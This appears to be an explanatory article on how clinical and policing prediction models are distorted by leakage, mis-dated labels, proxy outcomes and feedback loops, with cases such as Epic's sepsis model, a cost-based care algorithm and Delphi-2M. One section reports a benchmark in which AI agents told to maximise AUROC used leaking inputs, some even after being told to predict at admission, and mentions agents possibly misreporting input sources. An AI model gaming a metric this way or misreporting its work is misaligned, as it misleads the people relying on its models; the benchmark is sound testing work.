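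The inputs differed more than one would guess from the AUROC. Of the model's 8,070 inputs, 77% differed between the two sources on at least one patient-day, and 20% differed on more than 1% of patient-days. Some differences arose because staff change a medication's start and end dates as the treatment plan changes, or because the flag that marks a laboratory result as abnormal can arrive up to a day after the result. Others were engineering faults, such as two systems coding the same ward differently.

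Ötles and colleagues reduced the problem by using records of the drugs patients had received instead of the drugs doctors had ordered, because doctors often cancel or change orders. A more general solution would be to store every version of the database, so that researchers could train a model on exactly the data it would have had at the time of each prediction. But hospital systems usually overwrite old values, since staff caring for a patient need the current ones.

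### Labels from the wrong admission

Labels can have the wrong date too. In *Leakage- and Label-Aware Benchmarking of Class-Imbalance Strategies for Multimodal Chest X-Ray*, Bui, Tran and colleagues (2026) audited a dataset of 29,083 chest X-rays from 10,479 MIMIC-IV patients. Each X-ray had labels for eight conditions, including pneumonia and fracture. By going back to the original codes, they worked out that the labels came from a keyword search of a single admission per patient. The dataset's creators had then copied the result to all of that patient's X-rays.

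As a result, only 36.0% of the X-rays had labels from their own admission. Another 31.9% had labels from an earlier admission and 32.0% from a later one. If a woman had pneumonia on her last visit, a clear X-ray from three years earlier would be labeled as pneumonia. Correcting the dates changed at least one label for 36.8% of the X-rays.

The keyword search caused further errors. The most common match for "fracture" was a code for osteoporosis *without* a current fracture, and the search for lung cancer accepted a malignant tumour anywhere in the body. Only 14.4% of the patients labelled with lung cancer had a code for cancer that began in the lung.

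The dataset also repeated one set of vital signs and blood results for all of a patient's X-rays. When Bui and colleagues randomly split the X-rays into training and test sets, a model that used only these measurements and a few facts about the patient had an average AUROC of 0.960. A lookup table that found a training X-ray with identical measurements and copied its labels did almost as well by the study's main measure of accuracy. The model was mostly identifying patients from the training set, and its AUROC fell to 0.592 when the researchers kept all of each patient's X-rays in the same set.

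Diagnosis codes can still be useful if researchers handle their dates carefully. Bui and colleagues rebuilt the labels from each X-ray's own admission and gave a model the patient's age and the codes from admissions that had already ended, all of which would have been available at the time. It scored 0.741, compared with 0.637 for the best model that used only the images. But the model was predicting one set of codes from another, so part of its success may come from clinicians and coders carrying old diagnoses forward.

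### AI agents that choose their own inputs

Human researchers have traditionally checked for leakage, which is tedious when a dataset has hundreds of columns. Some teams now have AI agents build their models, including examining the dataset and choosing the inputs. *LeakBench* (Bao, Jiang and colleagues, 2026), released in October, tested whether such agents avoid leakage. The main task was to predict at admission whether a patient would die in the hospital. The available columns included length of stay, procedures and complications that developed during the stay.

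The damage from these inputs is clearer in *average precision*, also called AUPRC, than in AUROC. To calculate it, one ranks the patients from highest score to lowest. For each patient who died, one finds the fraction who died among the patients ranked at or above that patient, then averages these fractions. The table compares two models on 1,000 hypothetical patients, 10 of whom die. One model ranks 90 survivors above all ten deaths, and the other ranks only 10 survivors above them.

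| Survivors ranked above the ten deaths | AUROC | Average precision |
|---|---|---|
| 90 | 0.91 | 0.06 |
| 10 | 0.99 | 0.33 |

AUROC barely changes because both models rank most of the 990 survivors correctly. Average precision depends heavily on the patients ranked highest, who are the ones a hospital would act on. A model that ranks patients at random has an average precision close to the death rate, here 0.01, so average precision isn't comparable between datasets with different death rates.

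Bao and colleagues used artificial patients for the main test and set the strength of the leaking inputs to match an earlier study of real hospital records. In that study, removing the leaking inputs cut average precision from 0.444 to 0.242. In MIMIC-IV, leaking inputs added 0.38 to average precision but only 0.07 to AUROC. A team that tracked only AUROC might mistake the 0.07 increase for an ordinary improvement.

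The researchers told the agents to maximise AUROC. In half of the runs, the instructions also required the model to predict at admission and use no later information. The table shows how many runs used at least one leaking input.

| Agent | Told only to maximise AUROC | Also told to predict at admission |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-chat, August 2026 | 10 of 10 | 9 of 10 |
| GPT-4o, August 2026 | 10 of 10 | 4 of 10 |
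| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, September 2026 | 10 of 10 | 0 of 10 |
| GPT-6 Astra, September 2026 | 10 of 10 | 0 of 10 |

Nobody had told the agents in the middle column when the prediction had to be made, so they didn't break an instruction. A simple procedure with no language model chose the same kind of input by repeatedly adding whichever data column most improved AUROC. The two current agents followed the rule once they had it, but each had only ten runs, so their true failure rate could still be as high as about 30%. The August results are weaker evidence because the full logs no longer exist. A Claude model avoided the leaking inputs with and without the instruction, but in a much smaller test.

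A filter that looked for suspicious column names caught every leak until the researchers renamed the columns, after which it caught none. A better check traced each input back to its source. For example, a "risk score" calculated from age and length of stay is available only once both are known, so the check rejects it for predictions made at admission, whatever the column is called. This check caught every leak in the renaming test, though it would miss one if the agent misreported where an input came from.

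Tracing inputs this way catches anything recorded too late, but it doesn't catch inputs that reveal what doctors already suspected. In the MIMIC-IV version of the task, the model predicts 24 hours after admission and may use laboratory results from before then. A column showing which patients' doctors were worried enough to order a lactate test would pass this check.

### The Epic sepsis model

The best-known test for leaked suspicion concerns Epic's commercial sepsis warning system. Epic's electronic record software serves 54% of patients in the United States, according to the University of Michigan's *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection*. The sepsis model scores each hospital patient from 0 to 100 every 20 minutes. The first version was a regression model with fixed weights, and its inputs included antibiotics.

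Wong, Ötles and colleagues (2021), in *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested Epic's sepsis model on 38,455 hospitalisations at Michigan. Its AUROC was 0.63, much lower than Epic had reported. The model missed 67% of sepsis cases while sending alerts for 18% of hospitalisations, according to a summary by the NHLBI, the US heart, lung and blood institute.

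Part of the disagreement with Epic was about the label. One of the Michigan researchers explained in the university's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* that Epic had defined sepsis by billing codes alone. Those codes can't be used to tell whether a prediction was made before or after the sepsis began.

*Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment* (Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues, 2024) examined the timing of a sepsis model's predictions. It covered 77,582 hospitalisations at Michigan, of which 4.9% involved sepsis. The hospital had stored the scores as the model produced them, so backdated entries could not have affected them. The researchers took each patient's highest score before a cut-off and calculated how well these scores separated patients with sepsis from the others, then repeated this with earlier cut-offs. The strictest version used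 only scores from before the first sign of treatment, meaning an order for antibiotics, fluids, a blood culture or a lactate test.

| Scores included | AUROC | Sepsis cases that reached the alert threshold | Alerts that were correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| All, until discharge | 0.87 | 79% | 16% |
| Before the patient met the criteria for sepsis | 0.62 | 38% | 8% |
| Before any sign of treatment | 0.47 | 20% | 5% |

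The 5% in the last row is about the same as the share of all hospitalisations that involved sepsis, so an alert before treatment was no more informative than choosing a patient at random.

The usual cut-off, the moment when a patient meets the criteria for sepsis, doesn't exclude clinicians' suspicions. In 84.8% of the sepsis cases, clinicians had ordered at least one of the four items before that moment. The AUROC fell furthest, to 0.53, when Kamran and colleagues excluded only scores from after the first blood culture order, compared with 0.61 when they did the same for fluids. Doctors tend to order cultures when they strongly suspect an infection, so this pattern is consistent with the model picking up their suspicion.

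### Is early prediction simply harder?

The model might have done worse before treatment only because it had less data that early in a stay, which would affect any model. Patients with sepsis had a median of 22 orders for tests and drugs in their charts at the first sign of treatment, compared with 79 when they met the criteria. Kamran and colleagues divided these patients into five groups by the amount of data available. The model did worse before treatment in every group, but the gap was smaller for patients with more data.

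They also built a simple baseline model from vital signs, nursing scores, demographics and past visits, without any clinicians' orders. Its AUROC fell by 0.09, from 0.60 to 0.51, compared with a fall of 0.15 for Epic's model. If the earlier cut-off made the task harder by the same amount for both models, it would explain more than half of the fall in Epic's score, and reliance on clinicians' actions might explain the remaining 0.06. This division is rough because the two models may use early data differently and nursing scores also involve judgement.

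The scoring method, which takes each patient's highest score before the cut-off, probably contributed as well. Patients with sepsis met the criteria a median of 5 hours after admission, so many had only about 15 scores. Patients without sepsis never reached that cut-off, and their median stay was 86 hours, or about 258 scores. More scores give more chances of a high one. If every score were an independent random number, a patient with 15 scores would have a higher maximum than a patient with 258 only about 5% of the time. Real scores change slowly, so the effect must be much smaller, but a useless model still would not score exactly 0.5 in this test. Moving the cut-off to the first sign of treatment shortens the period for patients with sepsis further.

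The study is strong evidence that the 0.87 greatly overstated how much warning the model gave. The evidence that the model relied on clinicians' orders is weaker, because nobody removed the orders from the charts and recalculated the scores to see whether they changed.

### Epic's reply and the second version

An Epic spokesperson told Becker's Hospital Review that other organisations had studied the same model with different workflows and reported 44% lower odds of death from sepsis, and antibiotics about 40 minutes sooner, with no increase in antibiotic use. These results are compatible with the low AUROC, because an alert that repeats one doctor's suspicion could still prompt a nurse or pharmacist to act faster. But Kamran and colleagues cite a study by Burgin and colleagues in which the model did not shorten the time to antibiotics.

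Epic released a second version of its sepsis prediction model in November 2022. According to *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, this version combines many decision trees, and each hospital trains it on local patients. Its inputs still include procedures and medications, so clinicians' decisions can influence its scores.

*Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) tested this version on 227,091 visits to four US health systems. The AUROC ranged from 0.82 to 0.92 before patients met the criteria for sepsis, and from 0.80 to 0.90 before clinicians first ordered antibiotics, lactate or a culture. When the model correctly warned of sepsis, the median warning came between 1.4 and 7.1 hours ahead of the clinicians, depending on the site.

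This result is much better than 0.47, but the new model doesn't account for all of the improvement. The first version also did better in this study, scoring between 0.65 and 0.84 before patients met the criteria. The new study used a different definition of sepsis and included people who visited only the emergency department. At the two sites with the highest scores, the median visit lasted about five hours, so patients without sepsis had far fewer chances to get a high risk score. The fairest comparison is between the two versions on the same patients, where the second did better at every site, including before the clinicians' first order.

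The study also left out some of the hardest cases. The model is unreliable in the first hour if a patient has no blood count yet, so the researchers excluded patients who met the sepsis criteria in that hour. These patients made up 10% to 30% of sepsis cases. The study's definition of sepsis also required a culture and antibiotics, so it missed any patient whom clinicians never suspected of having an infection.

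At a threshold that caught 60% of sepsis cases, staff would still have to check between 24 and 69 alerts to find one patient who developed sepsis within the next four hours. By August 2025, 95 organisations with 731 hospitals were using the second version, and more than 100 organisations were still using the first.

*Real-world impact of a sepsis early detection model integrated into clinical workflow* (2026) looked at what happened to patients when one health system made Epic's sepsis scores visible to clinicians. The researchers trained models on 86,884 earlier hospital stays to estimate what would have happened without the scores, then compared those estimates with 14,254 stays over the following four months. Mortality was 1.21% rather than the expected 1.82%, and 43.5% of patients received antibiotics rather than the expected 47.0%.

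The study had no randomised control group, and the fall in deaths, a third of all expected deaths in the hospital, seems too large for the alerts alone to explain. Kamran and colleagues say sepsis contributes to about one in three US hospital deaths, so the alerts would have had to prevent nearly all deaths involving sepsis. Differences in season, patients or other care probably account for much of the improvement.

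## When the outcome is itself an institutional decision

Checking timestamps helps remove inputs that reveal the label, but it doesn't correct a label that measures the wrong thing. Suppose a model is trained to predict the billing code for an infection from each patient's insurance and a perfectly accurate blood test. Coders assign the code to 80% of infected patients with private insurance and 20% of other infected patients. The model scores best by giving the first group a risk of 80% and the second a risk of 20%, even though the blood test shows that everyone in both groups is infected. Every input is accurate and available before the prediction, so an audit for leakage would find nothing wrong.

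Many proxy outcomes are decisions of this sort, such as an insurer's payment or a police officer's arrest.

### Health costs in place of illness

*Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) examines a commercial algorithm that US health systems use to choose patients for care management programmes, which give people with complex illnesses extra attention from nurses and extra appointments. The health systems want to find the patients with the greatest medical needs, but the algorithm predicts how much each patient's care will cost in the following year. Its inputs are the previous year's insurance claims, including diagnoses, procedures, drugs and costs, but not race.

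The study used the algorithm's scores and the health records of 6,079 Black and 43,539 White patients at a large academic hospital. The hospital automatically selected patients above the 97th percentile of predicted risk for its programme. At that percentile, Black patients had an average of 4.8 active chronic conditions, compared with 3.8 for White patients.

The algorithm still predicted costs well for both groups. At the median score, Black patients went on to cost an average of $5,147 and White patients $4,995. Both findings can be true because Black patients cost $1,801 less a year than White patients with the same number of chronic conditions. Obermeyer and colleagues discuss several possible reasons, including difficulty getting to appointments, distrust of the health system and discrimination by doctors. Whatever the reasons, an accurate prediction of costs had to reproduce the difference.

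They counted chronic conditions from diagnosis codes, so their measure of illness is also a record. If Black patients had less access to doctors, some of their conditions probably went undiagnosed, and the true gap may be larger. Physical measurements also showed that, at the same score, Black patients had higher blood pressure, more severe diabetes and worse anaemia, although laboratory results exist only for patients whom doctors tested.

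To estimate how much the gap affected selection, the researchers simulated replacing healthier White patients above the cut-off with sicker Black patients below it until the two groups were equally ill at the cut-off. In the simulation, the share of Black patients among those selected rose from 17.7% to 46.5%.

They then trained three new models on the same inputs with different labels. The table describes the 3% of patients whom each model ranked highest.

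| Label used in training | Share of all costs | Share of all active chronic conditions | Black patients in the group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total costs | 16.5% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Avoidable costs, from emergencies and hospital stays | 14.2% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
| Active chronic conditions | 12.1% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

The models differed only modestly in how well they found expensive or sick patients, but the last one selected nearly twice as many Black patients as the first. Since the inputs and training method were the same, the label caused the difference.

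The algorithm's manufacturer repeated the main analysis on 3.7 million patients and counted 48,772 more active chronic conditions among Black patients than among White patients with the same scores. A new label that combined predicted health with predicted cost cut this excess by 84%, to 7,758. The improvement is large, but the measure again counts only diagnosed conditions, so it leaves out any illness that doctors missed.

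Ordinary validation would have missed the problem. *Representational Veracity in Data Science Health Research* points out that a conventional check would have approved cost as a reliable, well-measured quantity. The researchers found the problem by comparing the scores with something the algorithm had not been trained to predict.

### Strokes that reach the record

A patient's decision to seek care can affect the label too. *Does Machine Learning Automate Moral Hazard and Error?* (Mullainathan and Obermeyer, 2017) warns that health data measure inputs and outcomes imperfectly, and that algorithms can magnify the resulting errors. For example, a database usually includes a stroke only if the person sees a doctor who recognises it.

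*A bias evaluation checklist for predictive models* describes a stroke model in which colon cancer screening, sinusitis and accidental injury were significant predictors, and explains them as signs that a patient used a lot of health care. Suppose 2% of people have a stroke each year, regardless of how often they see doctors. If 90% of strokes are recorded among people who see doctors often, but only 60% among everyone else, the recorded rates are 1.8% and 1.2%. A sinus infection would then seem to predict strokes only because people who see a doctor about their sinuses are also more likely to see one about a mild stroke.

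Some of the association may still reflect the patients' health. Frail people fall more often, for example, and may also have more strokes. Recorded strokes alone aren't enough to separate this effect from differences in who seeks care.

### Sepsis defined by suspicion

No hospital database records sepsis directly, so the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention publishes a *Hospital Toolkit for Adult Sepsis Surveillance* to help hospitals count cases from their records. The reference site Medical Algorithms lists the criteria for an adult sepsis event:

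- A clinician took a blood culture, whatever its result.
- The patient received at least four days of qualifying antimicrobial drugs, starting within two days of the culture.
- At least one organ system showed dysfunction within two days of the culture.

The first two criteria reflect what clinicians suspected. The man recovering from a hip operation could meet both. The man with a drug reaction could too, if his doctor continued the antibiotics for four days, because sterile cultures still count. The man whose doctor prescribed antibiotics without ordering cultures could never meet the definition, however ill he became. Even organ dysfunction can be recorded because of a clinical decision, such as starting a new drug to raise blood pressure.

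The rule is useful for counting cases because it doesn't depend on billing codes and every hospital can apply it the same way. It is less suitable as a label for an early-warning model. If the model correctly warned that the man without cultures had sepsis, and nobody acted on the warning, the warning would count as a false alarm. Training on such labels would make the model less likely to flag the patients whom doctors miss.

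Removing culture orders from the inputs would not solve this, because the order is part of the label. The model would still learn to predict, from its other inputs, which patients doctors will culture and treat. The Epic model's failure to warn of sepsis before treatment was a problem with timing, but even a model that warned days earlier could be predicting that a doctor will suspect sepsis.

### Arrests in place of offences

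Police records have the same problem, and the people they describe have more reason to avoid being recorded. In *To predict and serve?*, Lum and Isaac (2016) compared drug crimes recorded by police in Oakland, California, with an independent estimate of drug use. They built a synthetic population that matched the city's demographics, then used a national health survey to estimate how many drug users lived in each area.

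Estimated drug use was fairly even across the city, but two largely non-White, low-income areas had about 200 times as many recorded drug arrests as areas elsewhere. Lum and Isaac then ran the police data through an algorithm published by PredPol, a company that sold software for predicting where crimes would happen. Each day the algorithm flagged areas for extra patrols. Black people were about twice as likely as White people to live in a flagged area, although the two groups' estimated drug use was similar. Lum and Isaac concluded that such software was "predicting future policing, not future crime".

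PredPol objected that it didn't predict drug crimes, explaining that police can enforce drug laws selectively (Mic, *Crime-prediction tool PredPol amplifies racially biased policing, study shows*). The study also did not use predictions from a working police system (The Markup, 2021). It is therefore evidence about what the algorithm does with this kind of record, but not about what PredPol's customers did.

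The estimate of drug use also has weaknesses. It places offences where users live, but people may buy or use drugs elsewhere. In the Human Rights Data Analysis Group's *FAQs on Predictive Policing and Bias*, Lum replied that most drug use happens indoors and that about 65% of the recorded incidents involved possession. Selling is probably more concentrated than use, so part of the clustering may be real, but a 200-fold difference would be hard to explain that way.

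### How patrols confirm the record

Predictions can also change the data that police collect next. Suppose two neighbourhoods, North and South, have the same amount of drug crime. Police have recorded 60 offences in North and 40 in South because officers used to spend more time in North. The department now has ten patrols, each of which finds two offences a week wherever it goes. The table compares two ways of using the records to assign the patrols.

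| Rule for assigning patrols | Patrols in North | Weekly offences found, North and South | North's share of all records after ten weeks |
|---|---|---|---|
| In proportion to past records | 6 | 12 and 8 | 60% |
| Eight to the neighbourhood with more records | 8 | 16 and 4 | 73% |

Under the first rule, a model that predicts 60% of next week's recorded offences will be in North is right every week, even though the neighbourhoods have equal crime. Under the second rule, North's share of recorded offences eventually approaches 80%.

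In *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing*, Ensign, Friedler and colleagues (2017) modelled an officer who chooses at random between two neighbourhoods each day, with probabilities equal to their shares of recorded incidents. If the officer finds a crime, it goes into the record and affects later choices. They proved that when the true crime rates are equal, the officer's long-run division of time is random and depends on the starting records, so the system never learns that the rates are equal.

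If a visit has a 10% chance of finding a crime in the first neighbourhood and an 11% chance in the second, the officer eventually goes only to the second, even though it has just 52% of the crime. This can take a very long time. If each neighbourhood starts with 100 recorded incidents, a rough calculation from their model gives the second neighbourhood only about 56% of visits after fifty years.

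The process can be much faster when old records drop out of the data. Ensign and colleagues simulated this using the Oakland figures, giving each record a 1% chance of disappearing after every round. In one comparison, police had recorded 609 incidents in one neighbourhood and 7 in another, although estimated drug use was only about 1.6 times as high in the first. Over 1,000 simulated days, the system moved toward sending every patrol to the first.

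Crimes reported by residents reduce this feedback because they can enter the record without a patrol. In the example with rates of 10% and 11%, suppose residents of both neighbourhoods report crimes at the true rate, and the system gives equal weight to their reports and officers' discoveries. Under Ensign and colleagues' formula, the second neighbourhood then gets 53.6% of visits, close to its 52.4% share of the crime. Feedback is therefore probably a smaller problem for burglaries, which victims often report, than for drug possession.

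They also found a correction in which the system discards a larger share of the offences officers discover in neighbourhoods they visit more often. In the example of North and South, it would keep 40% of the 12 offences found in North and 60% of the 8 found in South, leaving 4.8 for each. In simulations with PredPol's algorithm, this correction brought patrols close to the right division on average, though individual runs remained noisy.

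The correction works because the department knows how much time officers spent in each place. That kind of information was missing for the two districts with the same recorded illness rate. But the correction assumes that a patrol is equally likely to notice a given offence anywhere. If officers search more people per hour in North, the corrected records will still exaggerate crime there.

### Outcomes that a decision hides

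Some decisions prevent anyone from observing an outcome. Ensign and colleagues point out that researchers can learn whether prisoners reoffend only if someone releases them. This problem, called *selective labels*, also affects lenders, who never learn whether rejected applicants would have repaid a loan.

Suppose 1,000 defendants have identical files, but a judge also sees how they behave in court. Of the 500 who seem calm, 10% would be rearrested if released, compared with 50% of the 500 who seem agitated. The judge releases all the calm defendants and 100 of the agitated ones, and does not record anyone's behaviour.

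Police later rearrest 50 people from each released group, for a total of 100, or 17% of the 600 released. A model trained on these outcomes would assign a 17% risk to everyone with this file. If the court then released all 1,000, police would rearrest 300, or 30%. Neither more cases from the same judge nor a test set would correct the prediction, because outcomes are known only for people the judge released.

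If the judge had chosen at random among people with identical files, the released defendants would have been representative of the detained ones with the same files, and the missing outcomes would have met Rubin's condition. Otherwise, a more lenient judge's cases can help narrow the range of possible rearrest rates. Suppose she hears 1,000 similar cases and releases 900 people, and police rearrest 250 of them. The 100 she detained could have added between 0 and 100 rearrests if released, so the rate for all 1,000 would be between 25% and 35%. The stricter judge's cases alone allow anything from 10% to 50%.

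*Diagnosing Physician Error* (Mullainathan and Obermeyer, 2019) examines a similar gap that doctors create when they decide whom to test for a heart attack. Untested patients may later return to hospital or die, and these events give researchers some information about the cases doctors missed. Jailed defendants provide no comparable evidence about what would have happened if they had been released.

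Comparing judges or following up untested patients can reduce selection bias, but it doesn't make rearrest a measure of reoffending. Even if a court released every defendant, the rearrest label would still depend on where police patrolled.

### Using patients' reports of pain

Changing who supplies the label can reveal what the usual record omits. Emma Pierson and colleagues tried this in 2021 with knee X-rays. Radiologists use a standard grade for the severity of osteoarthritis, but Black patients tend to report more pain than White patients with the same grade. The extra pain might come from something outside the knee, such as stress, or from damage that the grade does not measure.

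The review *Artificial intelligence and machine learning in pain research* describes how Pierson's team trained a neural network on 25,049 observations from 2,877 people and tested it on 11,320 observations from another 1,295. The main label was each patient's own pain score for the knee. The network also learned to predict 19 features that radiologists had recorded, but its pain prediction did not have to agree with their overall grade.

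According to slides published by the National Academies, adjusting for the standard grade reduced the racial gap in pain by 9%, compared with 43% for the network's prediction. The prediction also accounted for more of the gaps associated with income and education than the grade did. Among patients with severe pain, replacing the radiologist's grade with the network's prediction would double the share of Black patients' knees that met the severity requirement for treatment.

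The X-rays therefore contained information about pain that the standard grade left out. The slides' stronger conclusion, that pain predictable from an image of the knee must be in the knee, doesn't necessarily follow, since other networks have used knee X-rays to predict whether people avoid beer. If Black patients reported more pain for any reason, a network that inferred race from the image could predict more pain for them. Adjusting for its prediction would then reduce the racial gap even if the network had detected no damage in the knee.

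Pierson and colleagues found that the network's advantage depended on a racially and socioeconomically diverse training set. This could be because some kinds of damage are more common in patients whom earlier studies neglected, or because the network learned to associate pain with group membership. A more convincing test would be whether the network predicts differences in pain among patients of the same race, with the same grade, at the same clinic.

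A pain score is also a record, and two people may use the same number for different amounts of pain. But patients' errors have different causes from radiologists' errors. If the remaining shortcut doesn't explain the result, training on patients' reports helped the model detect real damage that a model trained to predict the radiologist's grade would have missed.

### Predictions that change later records

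Once people act on a model, its predictions affect the outcomes used to judge it. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of radiotherapy for people with terminal cancer. To reduce overtreatment, a hospital uses a model to predict survival and treats only the patients predicted to live longer. The model correctly predicts shorter survival for patients with fast-growing tumours, but those tumours also respond better to radiotherapy, so the hospital withholds treatment from the patients who would benefit most.

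Suppose there are 100 patients with slow-growing tumours and 100 with fast-growing ones, and the hospital originally treated everyone.

| | Alive after six months, slow tumours | Alive after six months, fast tumours | Model's AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the model, everyone treated | 70 | 50 | 0.60 |
| After the model, only slow tumours treated | 70 | 30 | 0.70 |

Twenty more patients die within six months, but the AUROC rises from 0.60 to 0.70 because the difference between the groups has grown. A hospital that monitored only the AUROC would think the model had improved.

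A helpful model can have the opposite problem. Suppose it correctly gives a group of patients a 40% risk of deteriorating, and the resulting treatment halves it. Only 20% then deteriorate, so many useful warnings look like false alarms. If developers retrain the model on these records without accounting for the treatment, it may learn that such patients are fairly safe and stop warning about them.

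van Amsterdam and colleagues prove a related result about *calibration*, which means that predicted risks match observed rates. In their setting, a model can be calibrated both before and after deployment only if treatment stayed the same or the changes in treatment had no effect on the outcome. In the radiotherapy example, calibration would reveal a change, since 30% of patients with fast-growing tumours survive rather than the predicted 50%. It wouldn't by itself show whether the change was harmful, because a successful treatment also makes earlier predictions wrong.

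The mathematical setting assumes two groups of patients and doctors who, before they had the model, treated either everyone or no one. Real hospitals make less uniform decisions, but the basic problem remains. The researchers recommend randomly giving some clinicians access to a model and comparing their patients' outcomes with those of clinicians who don't have it. Such a trial measures the effect of using the model even when the model changes the records.

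Software that writes medical notes could alter the records without changing anyone's treatment or health. Suppose a clinic's patients have an average of three chronic conditions, and doctors usually write down two. The clinic then adopts an AI tool that drafts notes from recorded conversations and includes more of the conditions patients mention, so the average number recorded rises to 2.5. A model that counts recorded conditions would show a 25% increase in illness, and billing codes based on the notes might rise too. A researcher could look for a sudden jump if all the doctors adopted the tool on the same day, but if they adopted it gradually over several years, the change could look like a population slowly becoming sicker.

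## Models that continue records: health histories and text

A hospital that wants to predict strokes, costs and sepsis usually needs a separate label and model for each. A *generative* model of health records instead learns to predict the next entry, whatever it is. Repeatedly predicting an entry and adding it to the history produces a complete simulated future. The record is both the model's input and what it predicts, so the recordkeeping process affects both.

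### How Delphi-2M predicts the next diagnosis

*Learning the natural history of human disease with generative transformers* (Shmatko, Jung and colleagues, 2025) describes Delphi-2M, a small transformer with 2.2 million parameters. The model was trained on the disease histories of 402,799 participants in UK Biobank, a research project that recruited about 500,000 people between 2006 and 2010 and linked their health records to the study.

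Delphi-2M receives a person's health history as a list of codes, each with the person's age in days. The codes cover death and 1,256 diagnoses, and each diagnosis is listed only the first time it appears. The list also gives the person's sex and rough categories for body mass, smoking and drinking, which the model uses but doesn't predict.

The network converts each code and age into a list of 120 numbers and passes these lists through 12 layers. In each layer, a mechanism called *attention* combines information from an entry with information from earlier entries, but not later ones, so a diagnosis of diabetes at 50 can change what an eye disease at 58 implies. The network then uses the result to calculate a rate for every possible next event.

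Suppose the only possible events for a 60-year-old are diabetes, at a rate of 0.02 a year, a heart attack, at 0.01, and death, at 0.01. The total rate is 0.04, so the average wait for the next event is 25 years. The chance that this event is diabetes is 0.02 / 0.04, or 50%. To generate a future, the software draws a random waiting time for each event, adds the event with the shortest wait to the history and recalculates the rates.

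This method assumes that rates stay constant between entries, which would be unrealistic over decades. The researchers therefore inserted artificial "no event" entries about once every five years so the rates could change as a person aged. Training rewards the model for assigning high probability to the next recorded diagnosis and its timing. Someone who stayed healthy for ten years looks the same in the data as someone whose illnesses never reached the database.

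### The test in Denmark

The average AUROC for the next diagnosis was about 0.76 in UK Biobank participants held out of training, calculated among people of the same sex and similar age. It was still 0.70 for predictions made ten years before the diagnosis.

Shmatko and colleagues then applied the model, without retraining, to the registers of 1.93 million Danes. It used their histories up to the start of 2016 to predict new diagnoses in 2017. The average AUROC was 0.67, compared with 0.69 in a similar test on UK Biobank, so the model lost only about a tenth of its advantage over guessing. The Danish data had no information on smoking, drinking or body mass, which may explain part of this drop. Diseases that were easier to predict in one country tended to be easier to predict in the other, with a correlation of 0.76.

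This is good evidence that Delphi-2M learned more than the peculiarities of one database, but weaker evidence that it learned biology. Doctors in both countries check the eyes of people with diabetes, for example, so a link between diabetes and eye disease that comes partly from screening would appear in both countries' records. Shahin and colleagues prove more generally, for the class of models they study, that agreement between sites cannot establish shared biology and that disagreement can refute it only in combination with other assumptions. The AUROC could also stay the same if Danish doctors recorded every disease half as often as British ones, even though the model would then predict twice the recorded rate for each disease.

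Delphi-2M, using a person's whole history of diagnoses, predicted diabetes less well than a single blood test, HbA1c, which reflects average blood sugar over the previous few months.

### When a source of records is missing

UK Biobank combines diagnoses from participants' own reports, family doctors, hospitals, and cancer and death registers. Some sources are unavailable for some people or periods, so all the diagnoses they would have provided are missing together.

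Delphi-2M learned this pattern. For diseases that appear only in hospital records, its predicted rates were on average ten times as high for people whose histories included other hospital records. Hospitals diagnose 93% of cases of septicaemia, a serious blood infection, and the model predicted it at eight times the rate for people with any other hospital data.

A gap in the data can produce such a ratio. Suppose 100,000 people all have a 1% chance of septicaemia over a decade, but hospital records are available for only half of them. Each half has 500 cases. If hospitals record 93% of cases and other sources record the rest, the database will contain all 500 cases from the first half but only 35 from the second. The recorded rate will be about 14 times as high in the first half, even though the true rate is the same in both.

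Delphi-2M's input doesn't label the source of each entry, but the entry itself can indicate the source. Heart attacks are usually diagnosed in hospital, so one in a person's history suggests that their hospital records are available. The model can then raise its predictions for everything else that hospitals record.

Some of the eightfold difference almost certainly reflects real differences in illness. Many people have no hospital diagnoses because they have never needed a hospital, and people who have had operations or cancer are more vulnerable to infection. Shmatko and colleagues accept that some of the associations may reflect real clusters of disease, but think others are artefacts of incomplete data. They did not measure how much each contributes. Recalculating the ratio using only people whose hospital records are complete could help measure this. A model trained on the Danish registers,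 which cover hospital admissions across the whole country, would also help.

The problem can also spread to other models. The researchers trained a second version entirely on histories generated by Delphi-2M, and it scored 0.74 on real people, almost as well as the original. Generated histories protect privacy, but a model trained on them will probably inherit the effects of missing hospital data in Delphi-2M's training database.

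### Deaths before recruitment

UK Biobank recruited most participants between the ages of 40 and 70. Their medical histories cover decades of illness before recruitment, but the data contain no deaths from those years because participants had to be alive to join.

Suppose 50 of 1,000 people develop an aggressive cancer at age 50, and 40 of them die before 60. A study that recruits the survivors at 60 will find 10 people with a history of the cancer among 960. The cancer will seem to affect about 1% of people instead of 5%, and nobody will seem to have died of it in their fifties. A model trained on these histories would underestimate both the risk of getting the cancer and the risk of dying from it.

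Recruitment creates another false pattern. Participants reported their smoking and drinking when they joined, and deaths could appear in their records only from then on. A model could therefore learn that any answer, including "never smoked", raises the risk of death. Shmatko and colleagues reduced this effect by randomly moving the dates of the answers up to 20 years earlier or 40 years later. They note that this probably also weakened the real effects of smoking and drinking that the model learned.

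Volunteers for UK Biobank were richer, better educated and more often white than the British population. Recruiting more participants in the same way would not correct these differences.

### Predicting the next hour of a hospital stay

Other models use much more detailed records. In *EHR2Path*, Pellegrini, Özsoy and colleagues (2025) trained a language model on MIMIC-IV data to predict everything that staff would record about a hospital patient in the next hour, including vital signs, test results, drugs and transfers.

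They say the model learns both changes in the patient and "hospital measurement and documentation patterns". Its output lists only the items it predicts staff will record. If the output contains no lactate result, the model has predicted that nobody will report one in that hour, not that the patient's lactate is normal.

The researchers' scoring of the simulations has the same limit. They checked a predicted value only if the real chart contained a measurement within an hour of the predicted time, so the scores don't measure how accurate the values would have been for patients whom doctors chose not to test. Over 24 hours, the main version predicted laboratory values fairly accurately where they could be checked, with an average error of 8% of each test's normal range of variation in the data. It was much worse at predicting which tests would appear and when, scoring 0.23 on a scale where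 1 is perfect.

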